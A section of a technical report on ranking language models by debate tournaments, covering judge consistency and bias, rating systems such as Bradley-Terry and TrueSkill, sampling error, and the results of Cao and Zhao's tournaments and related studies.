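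Kappa is a questionable guide to judging debates, though. A debate judge only has to say which side was better, but kappa is lower for a judge who orders the speeches correctly and marks them more harshly than people do. The stronger models did mark harshly. Qwen-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2, a much older model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings. When Sternlicht and colleagues also compared how judges and people ordered the speeches, larger models generally did better, although OpenAI's o3 still did poorly. The results are a good reason not to choose a judge by size alone, but they don't show that small judges are generally better.

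In the same study, GPT-4.1 also wrote speeches on the same topics, and the best judge from each of five model families rated them above the human experts' speeches. GPT-4.1's speeches may have been better, but people did not rate them, so it is also possible that the judges all favor the style of language models.

### Close contests

Judges are least consistent when two answers are similar in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test of consistency that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and may declare a tie. A pair counts as inconsistent if the two verdicts don't match. In the easy version the six answers come from models of very different ability, while in the hard version they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

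| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy version | Inconsistent pairs, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |
| People | 15% | 33% |

The human figures come from 20 graduate students and a sample of 50 questions. Different people judged the two orders, so those figures reflect disagreement between people as well as the effect of order.

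SAGE compares written answers rather than debates, but the same difficulty probably applies to debates between closely matched models. This seriously limits a method meant to distinguish leading models, which are often close. Using more questions can average out random reversals, but it can't correct a steady preference, such as one for longer speeches. A judge with that preference could score perfectly on SAGE by always choosing the longer answer. Still, across 13 models, the less consistent judges tended to make more errors on questions with known labels.

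Adding judges helped only slightly. Feng and colleagues combined the verdicts of three strong models and compared the panel with its best member. On the hard version, inconsistency fell from 25.0% for the best member to 24.5% for the panel. With a panel of weaker models, it fell from 41.5% to 40.0%. Having several copies of a model debate the verdict usually made the results worse.

Inconsistency fell by about 16% in relative terms when the judge first wrote criteria for each question and applied them to every pair. Feng and colleagues conclude that judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next. In a debate tournament, the judge could write its criteria for a question before reading any speeches and use them for every pair of models that debates it. This would make the verdicts more comparable, but bad criteria would lead the judge to make the same mistake in every debate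 on that question.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Cao and Zhao's judge has to answer with the verdict alone. Khan and colleagues have theirs discuss each side's strengths and weaknesses first. This seems likely to help, but the evidence is mixed:

- Kenton and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to accuracy or reduced it. They suspect that weaker judges follow their own reasoning and disregard better reasoning from the debaters.
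- In a small trial by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 became more favourable to the side in favour of the motion. That offset its preference for the second label, so the order bias may have looked smaller only because a new bias opposed it.
- Sternlicht and colleagues saw slight improvements in most larger models, while some smaller ones got worse.
- Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model with adjustable reasoning, was somewhat more consistent at higher settings.

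So reasoning seems to help capable judges a little and may harm weak ones. Weak judges matter most if debate is to rank models stronger than any available judge. Reasoning may also undermine the instruction to name the stronger case, because a judge that works through the question is likely to reach its own answer.

### Unreadable verdicts

Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that some of the small models did worse with reasoning because a program couldn't find the score in their replies. Cao and Zhao's tournaments have the same weakness. Their program looks for one of three words and records "positive" if it can't parse the reply, so a reply that explains why Con won but isn't in the required format can be counted as a win for Pro. Cao and Zhao attribute the results of one judge, Mistral 7B, to this default. Under that judge, all four debaters had win rates of almost exactly 50%.

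If all of the judge's replies were unreadable, Pro would win every debate. All win rates would be 50% and the judge's measured accuracy would be 100%, even though it had never given a usable verdict.

Partial failure is harder to notice. It works like the rule that gives undecided debates to Pro. If failures are equally common whichever model plays Pro, the ranking stays correct, but the judge appears worse at telling the models apart, and better at finding the right answer, than it is. When judges fail at different rates, comparing them partly measures how well they follow formatting instructions.

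If the judge's reply is invalid, it would be safer to ask again, and if that fails, to leave the debate out and report how many were lost. Kenton and colleagues checked for invalid replies and found few. Alternatively, one can read the probability the model assigns to each permitted answer as its next word, which avoids parsing a reply. Khan and colleagues did this with GPT-4-Turbo when selecting the most persuasive of several draft speeches. This method produces a verdict from almost any model, but it can hide a judge's failure to follow the debate, since even a guess will be in the right format.

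## From verdicts to a ranking

Each verdict decides one debate between two models over one question, so ranking the models requires combining thousands of verdicts. The tournament format and the scoring method both affect how far apart two models appear.

### The double round-robin

Cao and Zhao used a double round-robin, in which every pair of models debates every question twice, swapping roles the second time. Eleven models make 55 pairs, and each pair holds 100 debates over the 50 questions, for a total of 5,500. Each model faces ten opponents and so takes part in 1,000 debates, half of them as Pro.

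If the same side, Pro or Con, wins both debates on a question, each model has won once, so a pair's result depends only on the questions that one model wins from both sides.

The number of debates grows roughly with the square of the number of models. A twelfth model would add 1,100 debates, and a tournament of 50 models would need 122,500.

### Four ways to score the results

In an invented tournament, models A, B and C debate 15 questions, with 30 debates per pair. A beats B 20–10, B beats C 20–10, and A beats C 24–6.

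The simplest score is the number of wins: 44 for A, 30 for B and 16 for C. Cao and Zhao use this as their main measure. It has no settings to choose and doesn't depend on the order of the debates, but it requires a complete tournament. If A and C had never met, B would lead with 30 wins to A's 20, only because B had debated twice as often.

Elo, which comes from chess, gives each model a rating R and predicts results from the difference between ratings:

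chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After each debate, the winner's rating rises by K × (1 − its predicted chance of winning), and the loser's falls by the same amount. The constant K sets how much ratings can change. Suppose A and B both start at 1,500, K is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, it rises to 1,516 and B falls to 1,484. B then has the lower predicted chance of winning, so its win earns 17.5 points, and B finishes on 1,501.5 and A on 1,498.5. If B had won first, A would have finished ahead.

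Language models don't change during a tournament, so there is little reason to give their recent games more weight, as Elo does for chess players, who improve or decline. Cao and Zhao reject Elo partly because its ratings depend on the order of games, and *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) adds Bradley-Terry ratings for the same reason.

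The Bradley-Terry model gives each debater a positive strength π and assumes that

chance that A beats B = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A computer then finds the strengths that make all the observed results most probable. With these strengths, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In the example, the strengths are 2 for A, 1 for B and ½ for C. These give A an expected win rate against C of 2 ÷ 2.5 = 80%, which matches the 24–6 result. If A and C had never met, the other two results would still give the same strengths.

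Only the ratios between strengths matter, so researchers usually convert them to a scale like Elo's with 400 × log₁₀ π. This puts A at +120, B at 0 and C at −120. When every pair has met equally often, Bradley-Terry always produces the same order as the win count, because a stronger model has more expected wins. Bradley-Terry also shows how far apart the models are and can be used when some matches are missing.

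Khan and colleagues fitted what they call Elo ratings all at once, by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual win rates, so the order of the debates had no effect. Their method is closer to Bradley-Terry than to chess Elo, which updates ratings after each game, though both use the same formula for the chance of winning.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games, describes each player's skill with two numbers, an average μ and an uncertainty σ. Cao and Zhao start every model at μ = 25 and σ = 8.333. They set β = 4.5 for how much a model's performance varies from one debate to the next, and τ = 0.01 to add a little uncertainty before each debate.

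When A beats B, the update works as follows:

- c = √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²), the total uncertainty in the result
- t = (μ_A − μ_B)/c, the gap between the models in units of that uncertainty
- v = φ(t)/Φ(t), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at t and Φ is the area under it to the left of t
- μ_A rises by σ_A²v/c and μ_B falls by σ_B²v/c
- each σ² shrinks by the factor 1 − σ²v(v + t)/c²

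An expected win has a small v and moves the averages little, while an upset has a large v and moves them more. With Cao and Zhao's settings, one debate between two new models moves the winner's average to about 29.1 and the loser's to 20.9, and lowers σ to 7.2 for both. As a model takes part in more debates, its σ falls and each result moves its average less.

Cao and Zhao chose TrueSkill because it works with incomplete tournaments, but Bradley-Terry does too. Like Elo, TrueSkill depends on the order of debates when it processes them one at a time. If two models start with the default ratings and each wins one debate against the other, the standard update puts the winner of the second debate ahead, at 26.4 to 23.6. The gap is small compared with each model's remaining uncertainty of about 6.2, and order matters less over hundreds of debates.

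The choice of rating method probably has little effect on the ranking when there is plenty of data. Khan and colleagues calculated both Elo and TrueSkill ratings for their 20 debaters and got the same order.

### What swapping roles implies

A model's win rate and the judge's accuracy both depend on how often each model wins as Pro. Write p(i,j) for the rate at which model i wins as Pro against model j. Then i's win rate is

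w = (p(i,j) + 1 − p(j,i)) / 2

and the judge's accuracy, the rate at which it upholds the reference answer in this pair's debates, is

u = (p(i,j) + p(j,i)) / 2

Separation, the distance of w from 50%, is half the difference between p(i,j) and p(j,i).

Both rates lie between 0 and 1, so u limits how far apart they can be. Their difference can't exceed their sum, so separation is at most u. The same argument applied to the rates at which Pro loses shows that separation is also at most 1 − u, so it can't exceed the smaller of the two. The limits below follow from this bound. The last column converts each win rate to the usual Elo scale.

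| Reference answer upheld | Highest possible win rate | Largest rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | No limit |
| 55% | 95% | 512 points |
| 75% | 75% | 191 points |
| 90% | 60% | 70 points |
| 100% | 50% | 0 points |

Cao and Zhao don't make this calculation, but their published figures allow it for one pair. Against DeepSeek V3, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B won 22% of its debates as Pro and 12% as Con. Llama therefore won (22 + 12)/2 = 17% overall, and DeepSeek won 83%. DeepSeek won 88% of its debates as Pro, so the judge upheld the reference answer in (22 + 88)/2 = 55% of the pair's debates.

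The judge upheld the reference answer in 55 of the 100 debates and sided with Con in the other 45. DeepSeek won 39 of the 50 debates in which it argued as Con, and Llama won the other six. Nobody checked DeepSeek's alternative answers, so a few may have been correct, but it is unlikely that most were.

The judge ranked this pair clearly, even though it chose the reference answer only slightly more than half the time. Separation was 33 percentage points, out of a possible 45. If the judge had upheld the reference answer in 90% of debates, DeepSeek could have won at most 60% of them.

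### A ceiling set by the judge

Cao and Zhao write that debate has "a theoretically unlimited measurement range". Accuracy on an ordinary test cannot exceed 100%, whereas a perfect score in a debate tournament requires a model to out-argue every opponent on every question.

Cao and Zhao are right that a debate score has no fixed maximum tied to the answer key. A model that beats every current opponent may lose to a later one, so organisers can keep the test hard by adding stronger opponents, whereas the questions on an ordinary test don't get any harder.

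But the bound shows that the judge's verdicts still limit how high a model's win rate can be. A model can win every debate only if the judge rejects the reference answer every time that model plays Con. As the judge upholds the reference answer more often, all win rates move towards 50%, and the models look more alike even if their abilities haven't changed.

The ceiling may also fall as debaters improve. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, as Irving and colleagues hoped, two strong enough models would each win nearly every debate as Pro, so they would tie. Cao and Zhao's claim holds only if strong models keep winning as Con, at least against weaker opponents.

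Harder questions might delay this, since even a strong Pro may fail to convince the judge of a difficult truth. They would extend the range of the test, but the method is meant to avoid the need for new questions.

A rating scale with no upper limit also doesn't guarantee precise ratings. *TextCraft* (2026) is a benchmark in which models play a text-based strategy game. In its tournament, GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its 100 games and has a Bradley-Terry rating of 797, with a 95% interval from 681 to 1,053. GPT-5.6 Sol won 49, and its interval, from 33 to 206, is less than half as wide. When a model wins almost every game, its results give little information about how far ahead it is. If it wins every game, the basic Bradley-Terry method can't assign it a finite rating. *TextCraft* avoids this by adding a tiny number of imaginary games to each pairing, but the resulting rating then depends partly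 on that choice.

### Tournaments with fewer debates

A Swiss tournament reduces the number of matches by pairing models that have done about equally well so far. Khan and colleagues ranked 20 debaters, built from four language models with different methods of selecting or revising their speeches. They seeded the debaters using smaller trials, paired neighbours in the ranking, re-sorted after each round and avoided rematches. In each match, both debaters argued both answers to each of 291 questions, and the one that won more often won the match.

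With 20 debaters, the usual rule of taking log₂ of the number of players and rounding up gives five rounds. Khan and colleagues stopped after four because the ratings already seemed representative and a fifth would have cost more. The four rounds took 40 matches (23,280 debates), while a full round-robin would have taken 190 (110,580 debates).

Debates between closely matched models also provide more information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information one debate provides about the gap in strength between two models is proportional to w(1 − w), where w is the chance that one of them wins. A debate with a 95% favourite provides about a fifth as much information as an even one. This is why *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, uses Swiss pairing to choose which documents its judge compares.

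Win counts are misleading in a Swiss tournament because models face opponents of different strength. In the *TextCraft* tournament, which also used Swiss pairing, GLM 5.3 won 50 games and GPT-5.6 Sol won 49, but GPT-5.6 Sol has the higher Bradley-Terry rating, 116 to 54.

Debaters still need to swap roles under Swiss pairing. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which ran Swiss tournaments between debate strategies, repeats every match in four configurations to cancel the effects of role and speaking order. It then adds the logarithms of the probabilities the judge gives each side, so a confident verdict counts for more than a doubtful one. This extracts more information from each debate, but an overconfident judge can distort the total.

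Cao and Zhao propose another shortcut for adding a new model to an existing ranking. The new model first debates a reference model near the middle, then one from the upper half if it wins or the lower half if it loses. Each match halves the remaining range. With 11 reference models there are 12 possible places, so four matches are enough, which takes 400 debates instead of 1,100.

This binary search depends on transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Cao and Zhao rely on the nearly perfect transitivity of their own results. But suppose a new model would beat all five references in the top half but loses to the middle one, whose style happens to defeat it. The search then puts the model in the bottom half without testing it against the top five.

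Random errors are less harmful. A model that would win 55% of debates against the middle reference has about a one in six chance of losing a 100-debate match, if the debates are independent. If it loses, it finishes just below that reference, one place too low, assuming that transitivity holds and the later matches go as expected.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge comparing answers from three models prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The judges compared written answers to instructions, not debates. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, such cycles occurred on about 4% of instructions when the three models differed widely and 8.5% when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, they occurred on between 21% and 23%, however far apart the models were.

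Most of the cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo judging each comparison in both orders, they found no cycles in the overall results for 20 models. The win rates were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, so on a single scale both would beat Claude 3 Opus equally often, but GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 72%.

These results suggest that a binary search is fairly reliable for finding a model's approximate place, but less so for ordering closely ranked models or when the judge is weak. Xu and colleagues also tested a more flexible version, which recalculates the Bradley-Terry ratings as it goes and uses them to choose the next opponent. It needs about log₂ M matches for a leaderboard of M models, and its rankings agreed with human preferences about as well as those from a full round-robin. Using one fixed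 opponent was worse. On average, two rankings that used different fixed opponents gave only 61% of models the same position.

### Adding a model to the ratings

Cao and Zhao prefer TrueSkill to Bradley-Terry because they want the scores of reference models to stay stable when a new model joins. They tested this by adding a version of Llama 3.1 8B they trained on the test questions. DeepSeek V3's Bradley-Terry score rose from 1,963 to 1,981, which they call a drastic shift, while its TrueSkill score fell only from 492.0 to 489.4.

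The raw score changes are misleading because the Bradley-Terry scores average 1,500 both for the original 11 models and for all 12 after the new model joins. The new model scored 1,244, 256 points below that average, so the other 11 had to rise by an average of about 23 points (256 ÷ 11) to keep it at 1,500. Nine of them rose by 23 or 24, DeepSeek by 18 and the original Llama by 28.

If every model's score rises by the same amount, their order and the differences between them stay the same. The table below, calculated from Cao and Zhao's published scores, subtracts the average change and compares what remains with the gap between the highest and lowest original scores.

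| Measure | Bradley-Terry | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|
| Original range | 948 | 210.3 |
| Average change | +23.5 | −0.1 |
| Largest remaining change | 5.5 (0.6% of range) | 2.5 (1.2% of range) |
| Average size of remaining change | 1.3 (0.14% of range) | 0.5 (0.22% of range) |

By this measure, Bradley-Terry was slightly more stable than TrueSkill, though neither method changed the order of the reference models. One added model is too few to show that Bradley-Terry is generally more stable, but the result doesn't support the claim that TrueSkill is.

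The remaining Bradley-Terry changes also make sense. The two largest are in the ratings of DeepSeek and the original Llama, the only opponents for which Cao and Zhao report the new model's results. New debates provide evidence about both participants, so both ratings should change.

One can get fixed reference scores by choosing a fixed origin. Khan and colleagues set the rating of one version of Claude 2.1 to zero and measured the others relative to it. One could also hold the average rating of the original 11 models at 1,500, or freeze their ratings and estimate only the new model's.

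The size of a point can also differ between papers, so comparing their scores requires more care. On the usual Elo scale, DeepSeek's Bradley-Terry score would predict about 890 wins in the main tournament, but DeepSeek won 759. The scores reproduce that total if Cao and Zhao multiplied 400 by the natural logarithm of strength instead of the base-10 logarithm. A 400-point lead in their table therefore means odds of about 2.7 to 1, not the usual 10 to 1.

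### Sampling error

A different set of questions would have produced somewhat different win rates. If n debates were independent, the standard error of a win rate w, roughly the typical size of the chance variation, would be √(w(1 − w)/n). DeepSeek V3 won 75.9% of its 1,000 debates, so its standard error would be 1.4 percentage points. The runner-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, won 71.8%, which is 4.1 points lower. By this formula, that gap has a standard error of about 2.0 points, so it is just over the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

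But the debates aren't independent, because all 1,000 use the same 50 questions. Each model argues every question 20 times, ten times in each role. If DeepSeek understands the chemistry in one question particularly well, it is likely to do well in many of those 20 debates, so we learn less about its general ability than we would from 20 debates on different questions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a standard error correction for related groups of questions that also works for repeated debates on one question. Each debate's deviation is its result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the model's overall win rate. The correction multiplies the deviations for every ordered pair of different debates on the same question, adds up the products and divides by n², where n is the total number of debates. Adding this to the square of the ordinary standard error gives the square of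 the corrected one. If results on the same question tend to go the same way, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

With 20 debates per question and an average correlation of r between results on the same question, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 19r). If r is only 0.1, the standard error is 1.7 times as large, which raises DeepSeek's to 2.3 points and that of its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 3.3. The 4.1-point lead could then easily be due to chance. The 0.1 is an assumption, but Cao and Zhao, whose league table has no error bars, could calculate the real correlation from their transcripts.

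Miller found that, on real tests, the correction multiplied the standard error by 1.1 for one set of reading questions and by just over 3 for another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing in which the standard errors reported for typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small.

Swapping roles removes part of the problem. A question that strongly favours Pro gives a model ten easy debates and ten hard ones, so it doesn't push the model's win rate in either direction. For a single pair, the correction can make the standard error smaller. Llama's 17% win rate against DeepSeek has a standard error of 3.4 to 4.9 points, depending on which questions it won from both sides, compared with 3.8 if all 100 debates were independent. In either case, 17% is too far below 50% for the 33-point gap to be chance.

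Comparing two models on the same questions usually reduces the error in the difference between their scores, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. Miller calls this reduction "free", but it doesn't automatically carry over to a debate tournament. Each question yields exactly 110 wins in total, so if one model wins more debates on it, the others together must win fewer. The models' scores on a question are therefore slightly negatively correlated on average.

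The bootstrap is a practical way to estimate the uncertainty in the ranking. Each repetition draws 50 questions at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, keeps all 110 debates on each question drawn, and recalculates the ranking. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of each model's scores gives an approximate interval. *TextCraft* resamples individual games within each pairing, which may be fine for separate games, but in a debate tournament the same procedure would ignore the reuse of questions.

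Even this interval may be too narrow with so few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 independent questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small tests. For a single accuracy figure, they recommend the Wilson interval, which doesn't shrink to zero when a model gets everything right. For groups of related questions, they prefer a Bayesian model that estimates how much performance varies between groups.

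Comparing many models creates further false alarms. With 55 pairs and a 5% threshold, one would expect between two and three significant differences even if all the models were equally good. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes every comparison in its correction, so researchers can't pick out the interesting ones before correcting.

Adding opponents or repeating debates averages out the randomness in speeches and verdicts, but it doesn't solve the main problem, which is that the ranking depends on which 50 questions were chosen. That matters little to someone who cares only about those questions, but most readers of a ranking want to know how the models would do on others.

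Ranking closely matched models takes many more questions. Suppose one model would win 55% of its debates against another, and each wins one of the two debates on half the questions. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 390 questions, or 780 debates for one pair. Cao and Zhao's smaller tournament on GPQA had 448 questions. If half of those were also ties, the standard error is 1.7 points, too large to tell whether Llama 3.1 8B, which beat Mixtral 8×7B by 51% to 49%, was the better debater.

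## What debate tournaments have found about models

In Cao and Zhao's main tournament, 11 models debated one another on 50 questions drawn at random from MMLU-Pro, with GPT-4o as the judge. Each model also answered those questions in an ordinary test.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Wins in 1,000 debates | Rank by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 1 | 718 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 2 | 759 | 1 |
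| GPT-4o | 72% | 3 | 581 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 4 | 636 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 5 | 564 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 6 | 621 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 56% | 7 | 385 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 8 | 348 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48% | 9 | 263 | 10 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 38% | 10 | 395 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 11 | 230 | 11 |

The two rankings are similar. The squared differences in rank add up to 24, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1 − 6 × 24/(11 × 120) = 0.89. Identical orders would give 1, and unrelated orders would average 0. With only 11 models, an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 0.97.

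Much of the agreement between accuracy and debate wins arises because the six most accurate models also won the most debates. If the top six and bottom five stayed the same but the order within each group were random, the correlation would still average 0.75. The actual correlation is 0.66 within the top six and 0.40 within the bottom five. The tournament therefore confirms the obvious gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral 7B, but provides much less evidence about models of similar ability.

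The split is also much wider in the debates than in the test. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered only two more questions correctly than Mixtral 8×22B but won 236 more debates. The debates may reflect a difference in reasoning that did not show up in the 50 test questions, or GPT-4o may have favored the top six models' writing style.

Cao and Zhao attribute Haiku's rise from sixth to fourth to better argumentation. But Haiku had 30 right answers, one fewer than fifth-place GPT-4o mini, so a different sample of questions could easily have given it a higher starting rank. GPT-4o fell from third to fifth while judging its own debates, which is mild evidence that it doesn't strongly prefer its own writing.

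Mixtral 8×7B moved the most. It answered five fewer questions correctly than GPT-3.5-turbo but won 132 more debates, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. That advantage may not carry over to other debates. When Moniri and colleagues matched versions of the same two models on 25 open topics, GPT-3.5 won three, Mixtral won none and the rest were draws. Mixtral 8×7B also finished above the larger Mixtral 8×22B, but by only ten wins, which is well within chance.

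If only each model's debates as Pro are counted, the top nine models stay in the same order and the bottom two swap places. Having the reference answer did little to help the weakest models. Mistral 7B won only 10% of its debates as Pro against DeepSeek V3, so DeepSeek persuaded GPT-4o to accept an alternative answer on 45 of the 50 questions.

Cao and Zhao also checked for transitivity. They found one marginal violation among the 55 pairings and describe the results as more than 98% transitive. The 11 models form 165 groups of three, and about 41 of those groups would form cycles if every match were a coin toss, so the results are far more orderly than chance. But transitivity is easy to achieve when the models range from 34% to 80% accuracy, and a judge that rewarded something other than ability, such as length, could also produce transitive results.

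### The GPQA tournament

Cao and Zhao repeated the experiment with five open models on the 448 questions of GPQA's main set, for a total of 8,960 debates. Llama 4 Scout was both the judge and the winner, beating every opponent in at least 78% of their debates. Since it judged its own debates, the table below also gives the other models' average win rates excluding those debates.

| Model | Average win rate | Without Llama 4 Scout's debates |
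|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 82% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 65% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 51% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 51% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 21% |

The order of the other four models doesn't depend on Llama 4 Scout's debates, so any self-preference affects only its own first place. Llama 4 Scout could still have favored Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta also developed. Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8×7B were nearly tied here, while Mixtral won 47 more debates in the main tournament. Mistral 7B finished below both each time.

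This ranking had no cycles, but that is limited evidence, because five models would avoid cycles about 12% of the time even if coin tosses decided every match. Cao and Zhao don't report how the five models score on GPQA as an ordinary test, so there is no accuracy ranking to compare with the tournament's.

The models tested are now old. Those in the main tournament date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest in the GPQA run are from early 2025. None of the 11 had saturated the test, since the best missed ten of the 50 questions. Debate is attractive mainly because it might separate models that all score above 90%, but neither tournament tested this.

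### The contamination test

Cao and Zhao also tested whether a model could improve its debate results by memorising the test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 50 questions using LoRA, which saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 82%, higher than that of any model in the main tournament. The trained model then debated the original Llama and DeepSeek V3, with 50 debates in each role against each opponent.

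| Match | As Pro | As Con | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama against original Llama | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Original Llama against DeepSeek V3 | 22% | 12% | 17% |
| Trained Llama against DeepSeek V3 | 26% | 6% | 16% |

Cao and Zhao conclude that the trained model debates worse and single out a "substantial drop in questioning ability" against DeepSeek. As Con, the model won six of 50 debates before training and three of 50 after. If training had made no difference, nine wins would split at least that unevenly about half the time. Reliably detecting a fall from 12% to 6% would take roughly 350 debates as Con for each model, seven times as many as they ran. The model's wins as Pro rose from 11 to 13, so after training it won one fewer debate against DeepSeek overall.

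The result against the original Llama is also inconclusive. The trained model won 46 of 100 debates, which gives a 95% interval of about 37% to 56% for its win rate, so training could have made the model slightly better or considerably worse.

The experiment does rule out a large gain in debating skill, however. Memorising the answers raised Llama's test accuracy by 32 percentage points to 82%, but the trained model won 46% of its debates against the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 80% accuracy, and its rating in the main tournament implies that it would beat the original Llama in about 83% of debates.

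The trained model gained little from the leaked answers, largely because the format gives Pro the answer anyway and makes Con argue against it. The gain would therefore have been small even if the judge had picked winners at random. The experiment shows that leaked answers don't raise win rates much, but it doesn't show that debate measures reasoning.

The protection may also be weaker against other leaks. Some datasets publish worked solutions as well as answers, and a model that had learned those would already have an argument to use as Pro. It might also have learned common mistakes, which would help it as Con. The experiment used only one small model, so there is no evidence on whether a larger one would benefit more from the same training.

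Even if the decline had been real, researchers would have needed a control to show that memorisation caused it, because training on a narrow task can damage a model's other abilities, including its ability to write a long argument. They could train a second copy of Llama on 50 different MMLU-Pro questions. If it debated just as badly on the original 50, the cause would be the training itself rather than memorisation.

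Cao and Zhao write that debate "exposes" contamination, but a low win rate alone doesn't identify a contaminated model, because weak models that aren't contaminated also lose. A better sign would be a large gap between a model's accuracy and its debate results. The trained Llama would rank first of 12 models by accuracy but ranks tenth by debate rating. No other model's two ranks differ by more than four places. Such a gap should only prompt an investigation, since a knowledgeable model that refuses to defend falsehoods could show it too.

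### Other rankings by debate

Researchers have compared the rankings from other debate tournaments with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. These votes determine the site's widely used leaderboard.

Moniri and colleagues ranked nine models with GPT-4 as the judge. Each pair debated each topic twice, and a model won the topic only if it won both debates. Their ranking reversed the order of three of the 36 pairs in Chatbot Arena's June 2024 ranking, a normalised Kendall tau distance of 0.0833.

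GPT-4 was also one of the debaters and won 24 of the 25 topics against four of its opponents. Self-preference can't fully explain its success, because it still won 21 topics to none against Llama 2 13B when Llama 3 70B was the judge. The two judges named the same winner in seven of Llama 2 13B's eight match-ups. The exception was its match-up with Mixtral 8×7B, which won 5–0 when GPT-4 judged and lost 8–4 when Llama 3 did.

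Three student volunteers also judged 50 debates between Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B, and agreed with GPT-4's verdicts 81.3% of the time. This may be weak evidence that they could tell the models apart. By GPT-4's verdicts, the larger model won seven topics, the smaller one won none, and 18 were draws. A draw usually means that the same side of the topic won both debates, so the students could match many of GPT-4's verdicts just by agreeing with it about which side was easier to defend.

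*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses no dataset. Instead, a model writes new questions in eight categories, including mathematics, coding and role-play. Two other models debate each question over three rounds, criticising each other's answers and asking follow-up questions meant to expose weaknesses. The judges are the five highest-ranked models unrelated to the debaters. They vote, read one another's reasons and vote again, and the majority decides.

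In one debate, Yi-34B-Chat miscounted the ways to arrange the letters of "LETTER". Claude 3 Haiku pointed out the errors and asked about "BANANA", and Yi made a similar mistake. In another debate, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo both solved a problem about an infinite series. The judges called a tie based on those first answers alone, but after reading the rest of the debate they favoured GPT-4 Turbo, whose explanation of the theory was fuller. On a saturated test, where most first answers are right, debate would have to separate models in this way.

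Auto-Arena's ranking of nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.917 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.867 when the judges saw only the first answers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the debates improved the ranking, but one model moving two places could produce that difference. After they added six more models, the correlation was 0.921. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 grades without any debate, had a correlation of 0.887 on the same 15 models.

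Auto-Arena uses new questions to guard against contamination, a different defence from Cao and Zhao's. Zhao and colleagues searched the web for exact fragments of 100 Auto-Arena questions and 100 MMLU questions, and found matches for 2% and 42% of them respectively. But a looser check for similar wording still flagged 28% of the Auto-Arena questions, compared with 41% of MMLU's.

The 2024 post about FlagEval-Debate on Hugging Face reports that a few hundred matches were enough to show clear differences between models, and argues that ordinary arenas need many more. But it identifies the models only by number, so readers can't compare the results with other rankings.

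In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, Pecher (2026) warns that a debate may not put enough pressure on models to benchmark them accurately. Pecher's debates have no judge and no assigned sides. Several models answer the same questions, criticise one another and revise their answers, and Pecher scores the revised answers against the dataset. In a mixed group of four, scores improved overall and moved closer together. In groups of four identical models, scores stayed flat or fell slightly, whatever the model's size.

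Mistral Large, the biggest model in the mixed group, started ahead of the much smaller Qwen3 Coder but fell behind it during the debate. Qwen3 Coder had a stronger critic to learn from and Mistral Large didn't, so Pecher doesn't conclude that Qwen3 Coder is better. The proposed remedy is for every model to face the same eight critics, from different developers and of different sizes.

Cao and Zhao partly solve this problem by assigning sides, since Con can't agree with Pro. But Con's instructions don't make it a capable opponent. If neither model can find the weak point in the other's case, the verdict will depend on style or on what the judge already believes. Pecher also found that debate achieved little on questions of pure recall, such as the Queen's exact words to her mirror in Disney's *Snow White*. The models had nothing to reason about and didn't address each other's arguments. An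 ordinary test is probably better for such questions.

| Ranking | Judge | Outside yardstick | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Zhao, MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | Accuracy on the same questions | Spearman 0.89, 11 models |
| Cao and Zhao, GPQA | Llama 4 Scout | None | – |
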